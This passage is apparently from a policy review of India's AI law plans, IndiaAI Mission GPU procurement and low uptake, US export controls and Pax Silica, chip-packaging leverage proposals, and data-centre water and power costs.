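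The report that MeitY now thinks the time is right for such a law comes from remarks Krishnan made on 3 July. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes them at length, and they are more tentative than the headline. "It appears that the time is getting right," he said, and the ministry would "start looking at it". He thought existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but that India might need something more. He said officials could prepare a draft, but he could not say when a law would come out. On 9 July he said the ministry would begin consulting interested groups and drafting the law.

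On 8 October, Vaishnaw said that MeitY would publish a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject. He added that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, IANS reported. On 23 October he said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded a law, and he promised the paper in the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He did not say what had changed the government's mind or what duties a law might contain, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) pointed out. The government has therefore announced that it will stop waiting, but it has not described the evidence behind that decision, which is the step Mohanty and Sahu cared about most.

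MeitY missed the first deadline for the consultation paper in early November. On 6 December the paper was still delayed, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Models may keep changing faster than officials can study them, which weakens the case for waiting until the risks are settled. It also weakens Kumar's case, since detailed obligations could go out of date just as quickly. For now, the government says it intends to legislate but has no AI bill, and it is unclear whether a future law would bind the developers of AI models or only add to the duties of platforms.

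## How should India build and use its computing capacity?

Bhandari thinks India should make something that foreign AI companies need, so it can bargain for the chips and models it cannot make. So far the government has mostly subsidised Indian users' access to foreign chips.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet gave the IndiaAI Mission Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). Compute is one of the mission's seven "pillars". The others are Indian-made models, a shared data platform, AI applications, skills, finance for startups, and safe and ethical AI. Compute's share is Rs 4,564 crore, or 44 percent of the total, according to Mohanty and Sahu's second chapter in the 2024 guide by Bhandari and colleagues.

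Companies bid to supply computing time, and the winners buy and run the GPUs. The government subsidises the computing time for approved users such as startups and researchers. Fourteen companies had won bids by October 2026, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about Rs 115 per GPU per hour. Startups and academics pay about Rs 65, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament reported by Lokmat Times (2026).

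The mission's first target was 10,000 GPUs, and in March 2026 the same minister said it had "onboarded" 38,231. That figure may include chips that are not yet running. In June 2025, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that two of the ten first-round winners, Jio and CtrlS, had not yet deployed their GPUs.

At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs, according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026), a notice on a ministry website. The government also set a target of 100,000 by the end of the year, which it will almost certainly miss. A Digital India page updated on 5 November still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand". Other counts are higher but harder to trust. A headline in Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore*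 (2026) put the number at 45,000 in June, and an undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, put it at 62,000, which would still leave the mission 38,000 short of the target.

### Is anyone using the GPUs?

In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu warned that India had no reliable data on how people were using its existing compute, which made future demand hard to predict. They wanted the national auditor or an independent committee to audit the National Supercomputing Mission, an older programme that equips research institutions, and to publish who used its machines and for what. Bhandari's introduction describes the proposal as an audit of "the existing landscape", which sounds wider than the single programme they named.

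Mohanty and Sahu also wanted the government to decide which uses of computing capacity should come first. They suggested national security, strategic sectors such as space and energy, and scientific research in the public interest. They advised it to acquire chips in batches, so that the chips would not be out of date before anyone used them.

Most official figures since then have described supply. The supercomputing programme had 40 machines with a combined capacity of 68 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The nearest thing to a figure for use is in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), which reports that the IndiaAI Mission had approved 237 projects and sanctioned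 about 9.3 million GPU hours by August.

Running day and night, 38,000 GPUs would supply that many GPU-hours in about ten days. The figure can't be used to tell how busy the GPUs are, because it may leave out the twenty foundation models that ANI lists separately, and users may not have used all the hours they were granted.

In October, a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government has agreed to let the providers sell computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In the next round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time itself and hand it out as people apply. This purchase moves much of the risk of idle machines from the companies to the taxpayer.

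Mohanty and Sahu reported in 2024 that some people doubted there would be enough demand, and low uptake now suggests they were right. But Indian developers may still need more compute. They may find the application process slow, or lack the data and staff to use what they are offered. An audit could show why uptake is low, though it would have been more useful before the government committed to five years of purchases.

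Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the spending itself, because computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and a GPU is close to scrap after about eight years. He thinks India's advantage is its languages and the data it could collect in them. The low uptake supports his case. But his argument about price assumes that foreign suppliers will always be allowed to sell to India, and Bhandari no longer takes that for granted.

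### From asking for access to bargaining for it

In his 2023 essay on export controls, Bhandari hoped that diplomacy with Washington would secure India's access, and pointed to two bills in the US Congress. One would have cut the notice period for arms sales to India from thirty days to fifteen, and the other would have eased exports of high-performance computers. He thought it was "as convenient a time as ever" to seek better access. He did not discuss what India could offer or withhold in return.

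American policy then became less predictable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted eighteen countries, but not India, from limits on importing AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but Bhandari points out that a US government watchdog has since questioned whether the rescission is legally complete. He also cites India's exclusion from early access to Anthropic's Mythos, and a later US government order that made the company suspend access to another model, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. He now calls it a "comfortable" assumption that India can keep buying compute abroad and running models trained elsewhere.

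Bhandari had been urging India to look at hardware since 2023. What he added in 2026 was the idea of using it to bargain.

Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on technology supply chains, appeared between the two essays on compute and access. The first countries signed it in December 2025 without India, which joined in February 2026, on the last day of the AI summit. *Inside the Tent*, in India's World, describes it as an effort to align partners on semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals to reduce their dependence on others.

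Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, reads the Pax Silica declaration as mainly about AI. It mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. He sees it as a way for the United States to spread its AI technology and keep out China's. The declaration also offers "trusted partners" access to the full range of American AI technology, so far without licences, which reverses the approach of the Diffusion Rule.

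Bhandari called Pax Silica "a good start" but wrote that "we should hold our applause" until the details were settled. He wanted Washington to promise not to withdraw technology arbitrarily once India had adopted it. The later Fable 5 order suggests that he was right to ask. *India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework* (Desai, 2026) describes India's entry as a decisive move away from "cautious equidistance". Bhandari expects less change. He thinks India will keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and that if it excludes Chinese suppliers, it will do so for its own reasons.

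### The April 2026 essay

Bhandari sets out his own plan in "India's AI Compute Question", an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues. He starts with the Principal Scientific Adviser's December 2025 white paper, which proposes treating compute, datasets and models as digital public goods. Under this proposal, India would first agree on standards and access rules, then let users reach data held in different places, and eventually coordinate the exchange of compute. Bhandari calls the paper "thoughtful" but says it deals with access within India, not India's place in the world.

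In July, Bhandari compared a good system for sharing imported GPUs to a subsidised bus on an expensive toll road. The comparison is fair, because the subsidy lowers the price for users but not the cost of the chips. His own proposals would not lower that cost much either, because Nvidia would still set the price of a GPU packaged in India.

On India's place in the world, Bhandari borrows a bottleneck strategy from other Carnegie scholars. Under this strategy, a country finds something that lies between AI progress and its real-world effects, and builds its economic and foreign policy around supplying it. Bhandari makes five suggestions for how India could do this.

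**Bhandari wants India to map its demand for hardware.** During the conflict between the United States and Iran, India's petroleum ministry ordered oil and gas companies to report detailed figures on production, imports, stocks and consumption. He wants similar data on chips, circuit boards, server racks, cooling systems, switchgear and transformers. This would help India decide where to put data centres, but would be less help in finding bottlenecks, because data from Indian companies would reveal little about what foreign companies will run short of.

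**India should build on chip packaging.** AI systems are using more central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs, and Intel reported stronger data centre demand for them in late 2025. India's new OSAT plants, which package and test chips made elsewhere, could serve this market. Bhandari argues that making CPUs, including packaging them, is less demanding than fabricating the most advanced GPUs. But the best server CPUs also come from advanced factories that India lacks, so for now India can realistically expect to do only the packaging.

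Bhandari asks whether India could **move up Apple's supply chain**, from assembling its devices to helping supply its chips, but he does not say which chips or which stage of production. He puts Apple's exports from India at $50 billion. Apple's products draw on more than a dozen factories run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for both Apple and Nvidia. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing grew by 48 percent in 2025, while its smartphone revenue grew by only 11 percent. The Tata factory under construction in Dholera could not make the main processor of a new iPhone. Bhandari writes in *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing* (2026) that it will make 28-nanometre chips, an older generation, and might later reach 14 nanometres.

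Bhandari wants to link the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's chip programme, more closely to a separate scheme that rewards electronics manufacturers for production. The second phase covers equipment, materials and design. The government is redesigning the production scheme to favour exports and value added in India.

Bhandari recommends **freeing up trade in inputs**, repeating his 2024 call for lower tariffs on electronic components. Of his suggestions, this one depends least on AI, since it would help Indian manufacturers even if demand for AI hardware collapsed.

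Bhandari acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about whether American spending on AI data centres, which he puts at $400 billion in 2025, can last. He concludes that India should choose carefully which parts of the business to own, but should not stay out. That is reasonable, although a packaging plant built for AI demand would be among the first to lose orders if the spending fell.

### Would packaging give India leverage?

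Bhandari argued in 2023 that export controls hurt because the buyer usually cannot find a substitute. By the same reasoning, this plan gives India leverage only if India makes products that foreign companies cannot easily get elsewhere. Ordinary chip packaging does not qualify, because companies in Taiwan, China and Malaysia already do it on a large scale.

In July, Bhandari turned to a stronger candidate, advanced packaging, which AI chips depend on. It puts processors and memory very close together so that data travels between them faster. *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, also names it as a possible priority. Bhandari suggests that India make interposers, the layers that connect the chips in a package, because they need only 65-nanometre technology and most American export controls apply to other parts of the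 industry.

But this work is attractive to India's competitors for the same reasons it is attractive to India. If India can "easily" build the infrastructure, as he says, so can they. His model is ASML, which has bargaining power because it is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. It reached that position after years of work on a problem that others thought too expensive and speculative.

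A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Customers cannot switch packaging suppliers quickly, so an Indian plant that did the work well would give them some reason to stay on good terms with India. Business Today's *Tata Electronics-ASML tie-up signals India's semiconductor ambitions are moving beyond assembly* (2026) describes a global push to make chips outside China and Taiwan, and this also benefits India.

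Using that influence in a dispute would be much harder. Micron, an American company, owns one of the most important plants, and a threat to hold back its output would frighten the investors India has spent years trying to attract. India would also have more to lose, since it needs American GPUs. The machines for its own factories come with conditions too, and Bhandari notes that India and the Netherlands will have to agree on rules for re-exporting ASML's technology. Packaging would probably bring India jobs, skills and some goodwill, but not the "durable negotiating position" he hopes for.

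Chip design might be harder to replace. An analyst quoted by Business Today describes India as strong in design and engineering but immature in manufacturing. But most Indian chip designers work for multinationals, which own the designs, as Bhandari wrote in 2024. *Bricks without blueprints*, an opinion article in The Pioneer, proposes requiring subsidised foreign firms to develop designs jointly with Indian partners. That could give India something of its own to sell, or persuade the firms to build elsewhere.

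India's best existing position may be in electrical equipment for data centres. In his commentary on Pax Silica, Bhandari observes that Indian firms are among the world's ten largest suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear, which large data centres need. With ten large suppliers, this equipment is not a bottleneck, but the Indian firms already have customers, while the packaging plants are still looking for them. In the April essay, he mentions switchgear only as something to map.

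His July comparison of the government's semiconductor and AI missions is also less informative than it looks. Bhandari writes that the semiconductor mission "delivered" while the AI mission merely acquired GPUs. But the semiconductor mission began more than two years earlier, with Rs 76,000 crore, about seven times the AI mission's budget. Even so, he says the Micron and Tata packaging plants were only close to commercial-scale production in July 2026. Building plants takes much longer than buying GPUs, and Indian developers need compute in the meantime.

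### Should the machines be in India?

Ajay Kumar, the former defence secretary who wants an AI law, has a different idea of security. In the 2024 guide by Bhandari and colleagues, he argues that public compute must be physically in India and run on an Indian cloud platform, and that some of it might be kept off the cloud for classified work. He worries about dependence on foreign cloud companies, citing a study in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google held nearly 70 percent of the global public cloud market. He recommends that India act as a "smart fast follower" rather than try to match American or Chinese GPU numbers.

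The IndiaAI Mission partly fits this advice, since Indian companies such as Jio and Tata Communications supply GPUs to it. Mohanty and Sahu thought renting from private companies was still a weakness because the government might not control the machines in an emergency. They thought this mattered most for defence, space and telecoms.

Kumar's plan and Bhandari's protect India from different dangers. An Indian-controlled data centre in Mumbai keeps working if a foreign cloud company withdraws its service, and it keeps sensitive data in India. But it does not secure India's supply of the next generation of chips, which the ministry says are "primarily manufactured in one country". The bargaining power Bhandari wants for India might help with the chips but would not protect data stored abroad. India could reasonably want both, though Kumar's plan is easier to carry out because it does not depend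 on how other countries respond.

Keeping compute at home does use Indian water and electricity. Adarsh Ranjan sets out the costs in the collection by Singh and colleagues:

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity | About 1.5 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts |
| Share of national electricity use | Under 1 percent | About 3 percent |
| Water use per year | 150 billion litres | 358 billion litres |

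Ranjan also estimates that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres of water a year for each megawatt of capacity. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would need about 38 billion litres, only a quarter of his total for 2025. That total may include water used to generate the electricity, but he does not say so.

Most of India's data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which Bhandari describes as the country's most water-stressed cities. India's grid also loses 16.64 percent of the electricity generated, compared with a global average of 6 to 8 percent.

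The IndiaAI Mission causes little of this strain. An Nvidia H100, the most common GPU in its first round, draws up to 700 watts. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that, 38,000 of them would need only about 50 megawatts. Private projects are far larger. Reliance has pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035.

Ranjan wants the government to set binding conditions on water and power before companies build these centres. Developers do not currently need a comprehensive environmental assessment, MeitY's green guidelines are only advisory, and states compete for investors with cheap land and electricity. Bhandari lists energy and water among the risks of physical infrastructure but does not say how India should manage them. His plan to make parts for other countries' data centres would put less pressure on those five cities, although chip factories also need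 a lot of water and reliable power.
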